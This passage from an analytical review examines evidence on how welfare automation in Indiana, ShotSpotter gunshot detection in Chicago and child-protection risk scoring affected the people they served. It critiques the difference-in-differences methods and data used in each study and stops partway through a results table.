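Indiana is still the clearest test of the method because of how the state ran the rollout. Twelve counties in north-central Indiana switched in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008, so every starting date is known. The state planned to introduce the system in all 92 counties, so the 33 comparison counties had not turned it down. They also kept the same eligibility rules and state records as the adopting counties. However, the order was not random, because the state left the most populous counties until later, expecting them to find the change harder.

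Problems began in the pilot counties. According to Government Technology, a federal official wrote to the state that applications there were taking longer to process than before. The state extended the system anyway, but halted the expansion in January 2009 and ended IBM's contract that December. Local offices went back to deciding cases, with more face-to-face contact, but kept some of the technology.

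### How Wu and Meyer made the comparison

Wu and Meyer made two changes to the standard regression. They used the logarithm of the number of people on a program in each county and month as the outcome, so β is approximately a proportional change, and −0.10 means about 10% fewer people. This approximation slightly overstates large losses, so a β of −0.19 means a fall of 17%. They also controlled for each county's population and its make-up by race, sex and age. The event study runs by quarter, from three years before automation to six years after.

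D stays at 1 after the state scrapped the system, so the regression estimates the average effect of having been through automation, including a period when the offices had caseworkers again.

The comparison group has 31 counties instead of 33 because Wu and Meyer excluded Marion County, which contains Indianapolis, and Lake County, on the edge of Chicago. These two held 22% of the state's population and 32% of its food-stamp cases, and none of the adopting counties resembled them. The remaining comparison counties were still richer and less rural than the adopting counties, with a median household income of $54,624 compared with $45,186, and 31% of residents rural compared with 40%. But food-stamp enrollment rates in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years, and the event study shows no divergence in any of the three programs in the five years before automation.

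Wu and Meyer had unusually good data, with monthly benefit records on nearly 3 million people linked to their tax records within the US Census Bureau. Few researchers can get this kind of access. The benefit records show when each person joined or left a program, and the tax records show what most of them earned before the system could have affected them.

### What happened to enrollment

| Change in people enrolled, relative to comparison counties | Food stamps | Cash welfare | Medicaid |
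|---|---|---|---|
| One year after automation | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average over three years | −10.1% | −19.0% | −2.8% |
| Average over six years | −7.4% | −13.2% | −2.7% |
| Six years after automation | −3% (not significant) | No difference | −2% |

Just before the rollout, the adopting counties had about 251,000 people on food stamps, 36,000 on cash welfare and 352,000 on Medicaid. Applying the one-year percentage losses to those numbers gives losses of roughly 38,000 people from food stamps, 9,000 from cash welfare and 14,000 from Medicaid. Some people are counted more than once because they used several programs.

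Cash welfare lost the largest share of its recipients and recovered completely. Wu and Meyer attribute the recovery to turnover. Indiana limits adults to 24 months of cash welfare, so few of the people enrolled in 2013 had been enrolled under IBM. Medicaid lost the smallest share, but four years after the state scrapped the system, enrollment was still 2% lower than in the comparison counties, a gap of about 7,000 people based on 2007 enrollment. Slower turnover may be part of the reason. In Indiana, 76% of people who join Medicaid are still enrolled a year later, compared with 52% for food stamps and 30% for cash welfare.

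If the estimate is right, withdrawing a system does not by itself undo its harm, and a study that ends at the withdrawal date will miss some of that harm. The Medicaid estimate is also statistically the weakest of the three.

### Losing people at entry and at renewal

Enrollment can fall because fewer people join or because more people leave. Wu and Meyer calculated a monthly entry rate, the share of people outside a program who joined it, and a monthly exit rate, the share of recipients who left. They averaged the changes over three years.

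| | Food stamps | Cash welfare | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rate before automation | 0.85% | 0.18% | 0.52% |
| Change in percentage points | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Exit rate before automation | 5.9% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Change in percentage points | +0.74 | +1.05 | +0.04 (not significant) |

Entry fell by similar amounts in all three programs, but exits rose a lot in cash welfare and food stamps and hardly at all in Medicaid. One possible reason is that Medicaid recipients had to renew less often. Cash-welfare recipients had to prove their eligibility again every six months and report changes in income in between. Food-stamp recipients had to renew every six to twelve months, and Medicaid recipients once a year. More renewals meant more chances to lose a document. But people on cash welfare were also poorer and may have coped less well with the paperwork.

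To separate the two explanations, Wu and Meyer followed people who were on all three programs in September 2007. Over three years, automation reduced this group's enrollment in cash welfare by 10.1%, in food stamps by 4.5% and in Medicaid by a statistically insignificant 0.5%. The figures for all existing recipients were nearly the same, at 11.5%, 4.2% and 0.02%. Because the same people, facing the same call centers, lost cash welfare far more often than Medicaid, the renewal procedures probably explain most of the difference between the programs.

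Automation tended to keep better-off people from getting food stamps and to push needier people off them. New recipients in the adopting counties had 8.9% lower incomes over the previous three years than new recipients would have had without automation, and they were 6.7% more likely to live with a disabled household member. Since the people who still got in were poorer, those who no longer did must have been better off on average. Among people leaving food stamps, incomes were 7.9% lower and disability in the household was 5.1% more common, so the additional leavers were needier. All 14 characteristics that Wu and Meyer examined for food stamps showed this pattern among both new recipients and leavers. The other two programs showed a similar but noisier pattern.

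The system discouraged some better-off applicants, but it also removed some of the poorest recipients. The average income of people still on food stamps hides this. It was 2.8% lower than it would have been without the system, which makes it look as though help had shifted to needier people. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found a similar problem at renewal without any automation. Recipients who lost their food stamps because they were given a late interview date were as needy as the average participant, and a quarter of them stayed off the program for over a year.

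The evidence on race is more limited. After automation, the share of food-stamp leavers who were not white rose 0.6 percentage points from 17.3%, a small increase but statistically significant at the 5% level. The share among cash welfare and Medicaid leavers did not change detectably. Among new Medicaid recipients, the non-white share rose 1.4 points, so white applicants were more likely than others to drop out at that stage. The adopting counties were 93% white, and Wu and Meyer's exclusions removed the counties with the largest Black population shares, so these results are little guide to what the same system would have done in Indianapolis.

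### Why the staggered start caused little bias

Wu and Meyer's main estimates come from the regression that can get the sign of an effect wrong. Here it did not, for reasons that the formula for the weights makes clear. One version of their three-year analysis covers 82 months, from October 2004 to July 2011. The pilot counties count as adopters in 46 of these months, a share of 0.56. From May 2008 on, 59 of the 90 counties count as adopters, a share of 0.66. The share over the whole data set is 0.33. The lowest weight, on the pilot counties in the final years, is therefore proportional to

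1 − 0.56 − 0.66 + 0.33 = 0.11,

if all counties count equally and the control variables are left out. It is small but positive. The waves started only seven months apart, in an analysis window of 72 months per county (108 months in the six-year version), so they were close to a single adoption date. About a third of the counties never adopted.

Wu and Meyer also applied Goodman-Bacon's decomposition. In the three-year analysis of food stamps, 83% of the regression's weight fell on comparisons with never-adopters, which gave an effect of −12.6%. Another 11% fell on comparisons between waves, which gave +1.8%, and the control variables accounted for the rest. For cash welfare, the comparisons between waves gave +14.6%. That estimate was probably positive because enrollment in the pilot counties was still falling when they served as the comparison for later waves. Without the never-adopters,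 researchers could have concluded that the system increased the number of people receiving cash welfare.

The bias remaining in the standard regression made the harm look smaller. The estimated food-stamp loss over three years was 9.9% with the standard regression, 11.5% with a stacked regression and 12.4% with Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator. For cash welfare, the estimates were 18.5%, 22.0% and 21.8%, respectively.

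Six months after automation, the share of residents on food stamps had fallen by 10% in the pilot counties and by 3% or less in the second and third waves. The difference remained when Wu and Meyer allowed the effect to vary with poverty, unemployment, population and race. They suggest that later counties had time to prepare, and that the pilot counties spent longer under the system before the contract ended. They also found that high-poverty counties lost more people from food stamps and cash welfare than other counties did.

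### Ninety counties or six regions

The standard errors behind these results treat each county as a cluster, but the state switched whole regions at once, and neighboring counties shared call centers and local economic shocks. Wu and Meyer therefore repeated the analysis with six clusters, defined by whether and when a region adopted. Ordinary clustered errors are unreliable with so few clusters, so Wu and Meyer used a wild cluster bootstrap. This method simulates data in which the system has no effect by randomly changing the residuals one whole region at a time. The p-value is the share of simulations that give a result at least as strong as the real one.

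| p-value | Clustered by county | Clustered by region, with bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps, three years | <0.001 | 0.059 |
| Cash welfare, three years | <0.001 | 0.071 |
| Medicaid, three years | 0.062 | 0.264 |
| Food stamps, six years | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| Cash welfare, six years | 0.012 | 0.129 |
| Medicaid, six years | 0.042 | 0.281 |

With regional clusters, none of the estimates is significant at the 5% level, partly because the test is weak with only six regions. The usual bootstrap either flips the sign of each region's residuals or leaves it alone. Six regions allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so even a very large effect can't produce a p-value much below 0.03. The p-values for the short-run losses in food stamps and cash welfare are close to that limit, and those losses remain convincing. The lasting loss in Medicaid is not convincing, because its p-value is not close to the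 limit and a chance difference between a few regions could explain it.

### The recession and the placebo programs

The US economy went into recession two months after the pilot began, and Indiana's unemployment rate more than doubled. Food stamp enrollment rose everywhere. If the recession hit the comparison counties harder, enrollment there would have risen faster, and the regression would have included that difference in the estimated effect of IBM's system.

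IBM also blamed the recession, floods in 2008 and a surge of applications for a new state health plan. Justice David rejected these excuses and held that IBM had materially breached the contract, and the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) affirmed $125 million in direct damages to the state. But the recession and flood excuses failed on contractual grounds, because IBM had not asked to change the contract when the economy worsened or given notice that the floods prevented it from performing. The ruling does not establish how much of the trouble the recession caused.

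Wu and Meyer's data help more. Unemployment followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Leaving out the 26 counties with severe flooding changed the results little, but controlling for county unemployment reduced the three-year loss from 9.9% to 6.6% for food stamps, from 18.5% to 15.8% for cash welfare and from 3.0% to 1.5% for Medicaid, where it was no longer statistically significant. Wu and Meyer describe the estimates as largely stable, but the food stamp estimate fell by a third and the Medicaid estimate by half. They also point out that county unemployment rates are partly imputed and might themselves be affected by the automated system, so the smaller estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

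Using logarithms creates another problem that these checks don't address. Before the rollout, 9% of people in the adopting counties and 7% in the comparison counties received food stamps. Suppose the recession had added 2 percentage points to both. The rate would have risen by 22% in the adopting counties and 29% in the others, and a regression in logarithms would have shown a loss of about 5% that IBM didn't cause. The event study found no such divergence before automation, but those years had no downturn on this scale. The problem could explain part of the long-run loss in food stamps and Medicaid, but not the sudden drop in the pilot counties, where enrollment fell while it was rising elsewhere. It matters little for cash welfare, because enrollment in the comparison counties stayed roughly flat.

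Placebo tests apply the same method to programs that IBM did not run, where the effect should be zero. Wu and Meyer found changes of −0.3% for Social Security pensions and −0.2% for Medicare, health insurance for older people. Free and reduced-price school meals fell by 2.9%, which was not significant. Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by a significant 2.8%. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers used to tell clients about these programs and that call centers did not. The declines could equally come from a trend in the adopting counties unrelated to automation. Such a trend would be far too small to explain the losses in food stamps and cash welfare, but it would be about as large as the whole Medicaid effect of −3.1% in the same analysis.

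The comparison counties may also have been affected, because IBM helped to process applications under the old procedures in every county and had taken over most of the state's welfare staff. If service worsened there too, the regression would understate the harm. To check for this, Wu and Meyer added border counties in four neighboring states to the comparison group. The food-stamp estimates barely changed, which suggests little spillover. They also compared Indiana as a whole with a weighted mix of states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, whose food-stamp enrollment had tracked Indiana's before 2007. The gap in enrollment reached about 10%. The automated counties had 48% of the state's caseload, so a 15% loss in those counties alone would produce a gap of about 7%. The excess may reflect harm in the other counties or the imprecision of comparing one state with a few others.

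### How much of the loss was wrongful denial

A fall in enrollment reflects wrongful denials, eligible people who gave up, and ineligible people whom the state rightly refused. The Nation reported that by 2009 more than a million residents had lost benefits or failed to get them, with denials up 54% on the previous three years. This before-and-after comparison does not separate wrongful denials from the rest.

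Some of the people who lost benefits were probably ineligible. Federal auditors check a sample of each state's food-stamp cases, and the share of Indiana cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national rate. Many of the people who dropped out while applying were also relatively well off.

Other evidence points to wrongful denials, particularly at renewal. In 2009 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told Indiana it had received complaints that people were being inappropriately disenrolled, or denied without proper notice of their right to appeal. In its lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman who lost her Medicaid and then her food stamps because she missed a renewal interview while in the hospital with terminal cancer. The state was seeking damages, so it had a strong reason to choose its worst cases. Enrollment figures for the adopting counties also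 point to wrongful denials. Food-stamp enrollment there began to recover when the state made IBM correct its performance, and most of the gap eventually closed. Ineligible people would have had more trouble re-enrolling, although looser checks could have let some of them back in.

Wu and Meyer conclude that the system greatly increased wrongful refusals among needier recipients. They infer this from the incomes and disabilities of the people who left, but did not observe whether each person was eligible for benefits. Needier people are usually more likely to be eligible, but an adult who reaches the 24-month limit on cash welfare may be very poor and no longer eligible.

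Federal audits measure wrongful food stamp denials by reviewing a sample of denials and terminations each year and calculating the share that were wrong. The Food and Nutrition Service put the national rate at 10.96% in fiscal year 2008 and 9.41% in 2009. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the audit does not estimate how much money the wrongly refused households lost. The rate also leaves out anyone who gave up before applying. If a state doubles its denials and still gets one in ten wrong, the rate stays the same even though it wrongly denies twice as many people. The public audit files that Wu and Meyer used identify only the state, so they can't be used to compare the 59 automated counties with the rest.

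## Gunshot detection in Chicago's police districts

A gunshot detector can harm people who never come into contact with it, because the officers who answer its alerts also answer calls to 911, the US emergency number. While they search a street for signs of a shooting, they can't attend a break-in or a fight. Chicago put one such system, ShotSpotter, into 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018 and switched it off in September 2024. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used the rollout to estimate the effect on emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. They found that dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to these calls, officers arrived 13% later, and the calls were 9% less likely to end in an arrest.

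### From microphone to patrol car

When ShotSpotter's microphones pick up a bang, the software locates it, and a machine-learning classifier then sorts likely gunshots from other noises. A reviewer at SoundThinking, the company that sells the system, checks the recording and rejects false alarms. Confirmed alerts go to the police, who pass them to the city's 911 dispatchers.

Dispatchers treat every alert as Priority 1, the category for threats to life, and send the same officers who answer Priority 1 calls from the public. About three officers respond to each alert. They must search within 25 meters of the estimated location for victims, witnesses and evidence, which takes 20 minutes on average. Once all 12 districts had the system, Chicago police answered about 70 alerts a day, which took roughly 75 hours of officers' time.

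The extra work is partly intended. Earlier research in Washington and Oakland estimated that residents report about 12% of gunfire to 911. In Chicago, the alerts doubled the number of gunfire reports that police answered. After shootings surged in 2016, the city installed the sensors first in the districts with the most gun violence, and ten districts never received them.

### Slower help for other callers

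Topper and Ferrazares used public records requests to obtain data on every 911 call from 2016 to 2022 that led Chicago to send a police officer. They focused on 3.6 million Priority 1 calls and excluded ShotSpotter alerts. They ran the standard regression by district and day, with additional constants for the hour and the type of call. About 8% of the calls reported shots, but leaving these out changed the results little. Their 2024 draft gives the effects in seconds.

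| Priority 1 calls | Average | Effect, standard regression | Effect, Gardner's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from call to dispatch | 282 seconds | +64 | +72 |
| Time from call to arrival | 771 seconds | +103 | +121 |
| Arrests per 1,000 calls | 25.0 | −2.3 | −2.7 |

Gardner's two-stage estimator gives larger effects than the standard regression, as expected from the formula for the regression's weights. District 7, the first to adopt, had sensors for 85% of the period. From May 2018 on, 55% of districts had them, and the share over the whole data set was 40%. If all districts count equally, the weight on District 7 in the final years is proportional to 1 − 0.85 − 0.55 + 0.40, or about zero. The delays took several months to appear, so the standard regression gives the least weight to the district where they had the most time to develop.

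An average district handles about 64 Priority 1 calls a day, so a drop of 2.3 arrests per 1,000 calls means roughly 640 fewer arrests a year across 12 districts. About 2.2% of alerts led to an arrest between 2019 and 2022, or roughly 560 arrests a year, though some of those would have followed from a 911 call anyway. On this rough count, the system shifted arrests from other emergencies to gunfire without increasing the total.

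Officers' reports are also consistent with later arrival. Officers recorded finding nobody at the scene 0.7 percentage points more often, from a base of 21%, and restoring peace 0.5 points less often, from a base of 6%. Topper and Ferrazares treat this as only suggestive, because officers don't always choose these codes carefully. They also found no significant fall in arrests on gun-related calls, and suggest that the alerts may have guided officers to gun crimes. But with Gardner's estimator, arrests on gun-related calls fell by 5.2 per 1,000 from a base of 34, more than twice the fall for other calls.

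Callers with medical emergencies waited 69 seconds longer for the police. Chicago tells ambulance crews to wait for police if the scene may be dangerous, so some patients may also have waited longer for treatment. Topper and Ferrazares did not measure deaths. They cite Wilde's 2013 finding that each additional minute of response time raises mortality by 8 to 17%, but a police delay matters to a patient only when the ambulance has to wait for the police.

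### Whether officers' time explains the delay

If alerts delay other calls by keeping officers busy, the delay should be longest when alerts are frequent and officers are scarce. Topper and Ferrazares found both patterns. Most alerts come between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m. Arrival times hardly changed on the day shift, but officers arrived nearly three minutes later on the 3 p.m. to 11 p.m. shift. On days when a district had fewer officer-hours than its median, the delays were 85 seconds for dispatch and 138 seconds for arrival, compared with 35 and 60 seconds on better-staffed days.

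They then compared days with many alerts to days with few, using only the 12 districts with sensors after the start date. Each additional alert was associated with an average delay of 6 seconds in dispatch and 8 seconds in arrival. These districts had about six alerts a day, so alerts account for about 37 of the 64 seconds of dispatch delay and 48 of the 103 seconds of arrival delay. These estimates may still be too high, because violent evenings produce both more alerts and more 911 calls.

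The alerts take up surprisingly little time for an effect of this size. Seventy-five hours a day is about 6 hours per district, or half of 1% of the roughly 1,280 officer-hours on duty. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) makes a similar objection. In 2024, Chicago police received 30,000 to 50,000 Priority 1 calls a month but only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without an accompanying 911 call, which is a reason to doubt that alerts had much influence on response times.

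Waiting times rise steeply when nearly every officer is already busy, and alerts cluster in the busiest hours, so a small load can cause a long delay. But Topper and Ferrazares calculate that Chicago would need 36% more officers to remove the arrival delay, which is hard to reconcile with alerts that use half of 1% of officers' time. Their calculation may understate what an extra officer achieves, because police schedule more officers on days they expect to be busy. If it doesn't, something besides the time spent on alerts must have contributed to the delay.

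### Other reforms in the same months

Two other reforms reached Chicago's districts at around the same time as the sensors, and an event study can't separate effects that start together. Strategic Decision Support Centers, rooms where analysts monitor cameras, license plate readers and crime forecasts, opened an average of 73 days before ShotSpotter started in the same district. In District 3 the gap was three days. Body-worn cameras started an average of about 283 days before or after ShotSpotter.

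Topper and Ferrazares could separate the effects of the centers from those of the sensors because nine of the ten districts without sensors also got a center. Controlling for the centers, which were associated with faster responses, increased the estimated ShotSpotter delay to 75 seconds for dispatch and 121 for arrival. Controlling for body cameras changed little. The centers also introduced software that predicts where crime will occur, but other researchers found that it changed patrols only in Districts 7 and 9. Excluding those two districts made the estimated ShotSpotter delays larger.

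These controls assume that a center has the same effect in a district with sensors as in one without. This is doubtful in Chicago, because police receive the alerts at the centers. The event-study estimates also became much less precise when the model included the centers, because the centers opened so close to the dates when the sensors were installed. The comparison of days with many and few alerts is less vulnerable to these problems, because a district has its center on both kinds of day.

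### Dates, missing records and the comparison districts

The 3.6 million calls come from only 22 districts, and the decision to install sensors applied to whole districts. Topper and Ferrazares therefore clustered standard errors by district and also used the wild cluster bootstrap, the method that had little power with Indiana's six regions. With 22 clusters, there are more than four million ways to flip the signs, so the test can detect a strong effect. The p-values were 0.012 for dispatch and 0.001 for both arrival and arrests. Leaving out any one district did not change the findings.

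The activation dates were less reliable than the calls. Official records gave only the month, and Districts 6, 9, 10 and 15 had no alerts in the dispatch logs until several months after their official start. For these four districts, Topper and Ferrazares used the date of the first alert instead, since sensors that send no alerts can't take up officers' time. Using the official dates gave similar results. A wrong date usually makes an effect look smaller, because months without the system are counted as months with it.

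Earlier trials make it harder to say when coverage began in Districts 7 and 11. Connealy, Piza and colleagues (2024), in *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL*, count parts of both as covered from September 2012, while Topper and Ferrazares treat both as uncovered until 2017 because they found no alert dispatches before the official dates. If some officers were already answering alerts, the delay in these districts would be underestimated.

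Arrival times are missing for about 45% of calls, probably because officers did not report reaching the scene. The missing share rose by 3.8 percentage points where ShotSpotter was active. This increase, significant only at the 10% level, could bias the estimated arrival delay. If hurried officers skip the report, the missing arrivals are probably late ones and the true delay is longer than the estimate. If officers skip it because they arrive quickly and have to act at once, the true delay is shorter. The dispatch estimate is more reliable because dispatch times have no gaps, and the dispatch delay was the same whether or not the arrival time was missing.

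The most serious weakness appeared when the ten districts that never had sensors were dropped from the analysis. The estimates stayed positive but no longer matched the main results. Topper and Ferrazares attribute this to losing nearly half the sample, but timing must also play a part, because every remaining district had the system by May 2018. Those districts can't be validly compared with one another after that date, and the delays had taken months to develop. The evidence for lasting delays therefore depends on comparing the South and West Sides, where most of the sensors were, with districts that had less gun crime.

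Such a comparison would be misleading if response times on the South and West Sides were getting worse for other reasons, and gun violence in Chicago did rise from 2020. Excluding 2020 changed the results little, but the data still included 2021 and 2022. The event study is more reassuring because its monthly estimates cover the first 23 months after adoption. That period ended by April 2020 even in the last district to adopt, so the violence that followed can't explain those estimates.

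Topper and Ferrazares also tested how much the two groups' trends could diverge before the results lost significance. The dispatch delay remains significant if, without the system, the gap between the groups would have followed a straight line, or if its monthly slope would have changed by no more than 0.2 seconds from one month to the next. A gap whose slope grew by 0.2 seconds every month would reach about a minute after two years, roughly the size of the estimated effect. The arrival delay remains significant even with slope changes of more than 0.5 seconds.

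The comparison districts may also have been affected by their neighbors' sensors. Dispatch took 21 seconds longer in districts bordering one with ShotSpotter. The standard error was 17 seconds, so this is consistent both with no spillover and with one large enough to make the main estimate too small. A large spillover is unlikely because dispatchers rarely send officers outside their own district.

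### Shootings, recovered guns and faster alerts

Connealy and colleagues tested whether gunshot detection reduced gun violence in Chicago, using monthly counts for each police district from 2008 to 2019. They divided the installation into 11 phases and used Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator to compare districts that had sensors with districts that did not yet have them. They found no significant effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other serious gun crimes or 911 reports of shots. Police recovered about 11% more guns in the covered districts.

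Connealy and colleagues caution that a wider campaign against illegal guns could explain the additional recoveries. The support centers are an obvious possible explanation because they opened alongside most of the sensors. But recoveries also rose by about 8% in the small pilot area that received sensors in 2012, years before the centers existed, which makes it more likely that the sensors helped. Results varied between phases, and recoveries fell significantly in one. Most phases covered only one or two districts, which is too few for the differences between them to mean much.

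The finding of no effect on shootings is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fatal shootings runs from 0.7 fewer to 2.5 more per district per month. The University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors, and estimated that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives a year. That is about 0.6 per district per month, which is within the interval. The Crime Lab put the odds that the system saves lives at only about three in four, and published its estimate in a newspaper article. The two analyses are therefore consistent, and neither settles whether the system saves lives.

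ShotSpotter would most plausibly help by giving police earlier notice of a shooting. Piza (2024), in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, reports that alerts in Kansas City, Missouri, arrived 93 seconds before the first 911 call. That cut the total time it took to respond and get victims to the hospital by about 12%. Police there also recovered more guns and ballistic evidence, but they did not solve more shootings, and the number of victims did not fall. The 93-second figure covers only gunfire that someone also reported. When nobody calls, the alert is the only notice police get.

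ShotSpotter may speed up police responses in Chicago by much less than police figures suggest. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites police figures showing that officers responded 2.4 minutes faster to incidents reported only by ShotSpotter than to those reported only by 911. According to South Side Weekly, researchers at Northeastern University used the location of patrol cars instead of officers' own reports and found that police reached non-fatal shootings and reports of shots only about ten seconds faster after an alert.

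Detroit installed ShotSpotter in some areas in March 2021 and in others in October 2022. In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues compared the two groups only up to October 2022, so the comparison areas did not yet have sensors. Violent crime fell by 6.5% and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, so the paper overstates the evidence that the technology reduces violent crime.

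Davis and colleagues found no significant change in travel time, which seems to conflict with the Chicago result. But travel time usually starts when a dispatcher sends a car, so it leaves out the wait for a free officer, which made up more than half of the arrival delay in Chicago. They also found 10.4% fewer Priority 1 calls unrelated to gunshots. If the sensors change which calls people make or how dispatchers classify them, response times before and after the sensors were installed cover different mixes of emergencies. In Chicago, Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of 911 dispatches.

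Reports of gunfire are an even less reliable outcome, because residents may stop calling once they know there are sensors. Tian An Wong and Divya Ramjee, who studied the same Detroit rollout with colleagues, told The Conversation (2026) that 911 calls about gunshots fell by 47% in the covered areas and returned to their previous level after about a year. In Kansas City, these calls fell but the number of gun violence victims did not.

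None of these comparisons measures how false alerts affect the people police find nearby. Piza found that in Chicago and Kansas City alerts led to stops and arrests about as often as 911 calls did, with similar results across racial groups in most cases. But the covered part of Chicago had about twice the nonwhite population of the rest, so its residents were exposed to more of these police visits in total. Chicago has agreed to pay $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors charged with murder based on an alert, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). It will pay another $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used alerts as a pretext to stop and search people.

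### Switching the system off

Mayor Brandon Johnson announced in February 2024 that Chicago would drop ShotSpotter, as he had promised during his campaign, and the sensors went off that September. Withdrawing a system provides a second test of its harm, because if alerts delayed other calls, the delay should disappear when the alerts stop. Chicago suits this test because officers are free for other calls as soon as the alerts stop, and because the mayor's decision did not depend on recent response times. In Indiana, by contrast, Medicaid enrollment was still lower years after the state had scrapped its system. However, all 12 Chicago districts lost their sensors together, so anything else that changed on the South and West Sides around that time could be mistaken for an effect of the shutdown.

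The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares beats, the small patrol areas within districts, using Priority 1 calls that did not report gunshots. The table shows how many minutes faster police responded in the later period.

| Periods compared | Beats that had sensors | Other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 | 2.04 | 2.18 |
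| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The project's headline figure was the improvement of 4.2 minutes. Ralph Clark, SoundThinking's chief executive, and City Journal correctly object that about half of this improvement also occurred in beats that never had sensors. The relevant estimate is 2.18 minutes, from the first comparison.

Both also point out that the six months before the shutdown were spring and summer, and the six months after were fall and winter. Priority 1 calls drop in cold weather, and probably by more where crime is high, so subtracting the change in the other beats does not remove the seasonal effect. Clark's company has a financial interest, since Chicago is still considering a new contract for gunshot detection. But the objection is sound, and anyone can check it against the project's public data.

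Clark also published the monthly gap in response times between the two groups of beats. From April to June 2024, responses were 1.3 to 1.8 minutes slower in beats with sensors than in the others. In July and August there was almost no gap. Responses in the beats with sensors were then 0.7 and 0.5 minutes faster in October and November, and 2.2 to 2.5 minutes faster from December to February. Clark attributes this to the seasons, but a purely seasonal gap should have been large in July and August too. The shutdown doesn't explain the figures well either, since it freed officers' time from the first day, but most of the improvement came three months later.

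Comparing the same months in two years removes most of the seasonal effect and still leaves a difference of 1.26 minutes. Clark argues that a proper year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, but he gives no figure for it and does not discuss the project's own year-on-year comparison. He also objects that the South and West Sides are unlike the other beats, but this matters only if response times in the two groups were changing at different rates.

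Violent crime fell by 11% and homicides by 32% in the beats that had sensors. The sensors may well have been useless, but these declines do not show it, because murders across the United States have fallen by nearly half in four years. Areas that the police had marked as crime hotspots had almost the same declines as the beats with sensors. Falling violence may itself have freed officers for other calls, especially in the neighborhoods that started with the most violence.

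Clark also criticizes the project for leaving out gunshot calls. Rob Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, told WTTW News that police data did not always distinguish alerts from 911 calls about gunfire. Leaving out gunshot calls is reasonable for measuring whether ShotSpotter delayed help for other callers, but it means the analysis does not measure effects on the people the system was meant to help, particularly gunshot victims for whom nobody calls 911.

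The shutdown therefore modestly supports the rollout estimate. Its year-on-year figure of 1.26 minutes is similar in size and direction to the 1.7-minute arrival delay after installation, although it has no standard error. The two tests use the same comparison group, so they could share an error, although gun violence was rising for part of the first period and falling in the second. A stronger test would use dispatch times, which have fewer missing values, and check whether the gap in the winter of 2024–25 was unusual compared with several earlier winters. City officials want any replacement system to cover all of Chicago, which would leave no districts without sensors for comparison.

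## Risk scores in child protection across 121 US counties

The choice of comparison districts was a weak point of the Chicago study. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, avoided that problem by using no comparison places. He studied software that scores a child's risk of harm during a child protection investigation, and compared about a million investigations from before and after 121 counties began using it. After adoption, agencies confirmed maltreatment slightly less often overall, but more often among the children at highest risk. The software caused these changes only if they would not have happened in the same counties without it.

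In 2019, American agencies carried out about 4.2 million investigations and confirmed maltreatment in about 820,000 cases. A confirmation can lead to counseling, the child's removal from home or the permanent loss of parental rights. If the agency confirms nothing, its involvement usually ends. Black children were 1.9 times as likely as White children to face an investigation and 1.7 times as likely to have maltreatment confirmed.

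### How a score enters an investigation

After hotline staff decide to investigate a report, a caseworker visits the home, interviews the family and reads the agency's records on them. In counties with a predictive risk tool, software also calculates a score for every child under investigation. The most common tool, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, estimates the probability that the agency will confirm maltreatment of the same child again within 12 months.

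A probability above 50% usually triggers two reviews. The caseworker rechecks the evidence from the home visits and can ask for more. A supervisor reads the file independently and may order another risk review or question the caseworker before the agency reaches a finding. These reviews can change the outcome in either direction, because a second reader may notice neglect that the caseworker missed or see that there is little evidence for it. A low score can also lead staff to drop a case they would otherwise have pursued.

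Eckerd's product combines risk prediction, quality reviews during the investigation and coaching for staff, according to *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (Parker and colleagues, 2022). Since 116 of the 121 counties used this product, Eiermann's estimates mostly measure the effect of the whole package rather than the risk score alone.

The study included only places that used a tool during investigations but not at the hotline. A county that started scoring hotline reports at the same time would investigate a different mix of families, which alone could change its confirmation rate.

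### Matching children before and after adoption

The data come from a national file of investigation records that states submit voluntarily. They cover 1,028,074 reports from counties in Alaska, Connecticut, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, New Hampshire, New York and Oklahoma, which began using the tools between 2016 and 2019.

Eiermann matched investigations from the 12 months after each county's start date with those from the 12 months before. Matched children lived in the same county, had the same race, sex, type of reported maltreatment and history of confirmations, and were close in age and month of report. A regression then predicted each child's chance of a confirmation with and without the tool, controlling for the county, local poverty, agency funding, the share of children under investigation and a straight-line trend over time. The estimated effect is the average difference between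 the two predictions.

He also used regression discontinuity to look for a sudden change at the start date. This method normally compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the exam mark that earns a scholarship. Here the cutoff was a date, so he compared the last weeks without the tool to the first weeks with it. Confirmations dropped at the start date whether he used 8 weeks on each side or as many as 27.

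The table shows the changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns are checks. One leaves out the two months on either side of the start date, when staff were still learning the tool. The other uses a false start date for each county, a year before the real one.

| | Main estimate | Without the months next to adoption | False date, one year early |
|---|---|---|---|
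| Confirmations, all children | −0.8 (0.2) | −0.8 (0.3) | +0.2 (0.2) |
| White children | −0.5 (0.3) | +1.0 (0.5) | −0.3 (0.3) |
| Black children | −0.8 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.6) | +0.5 (0.4) |
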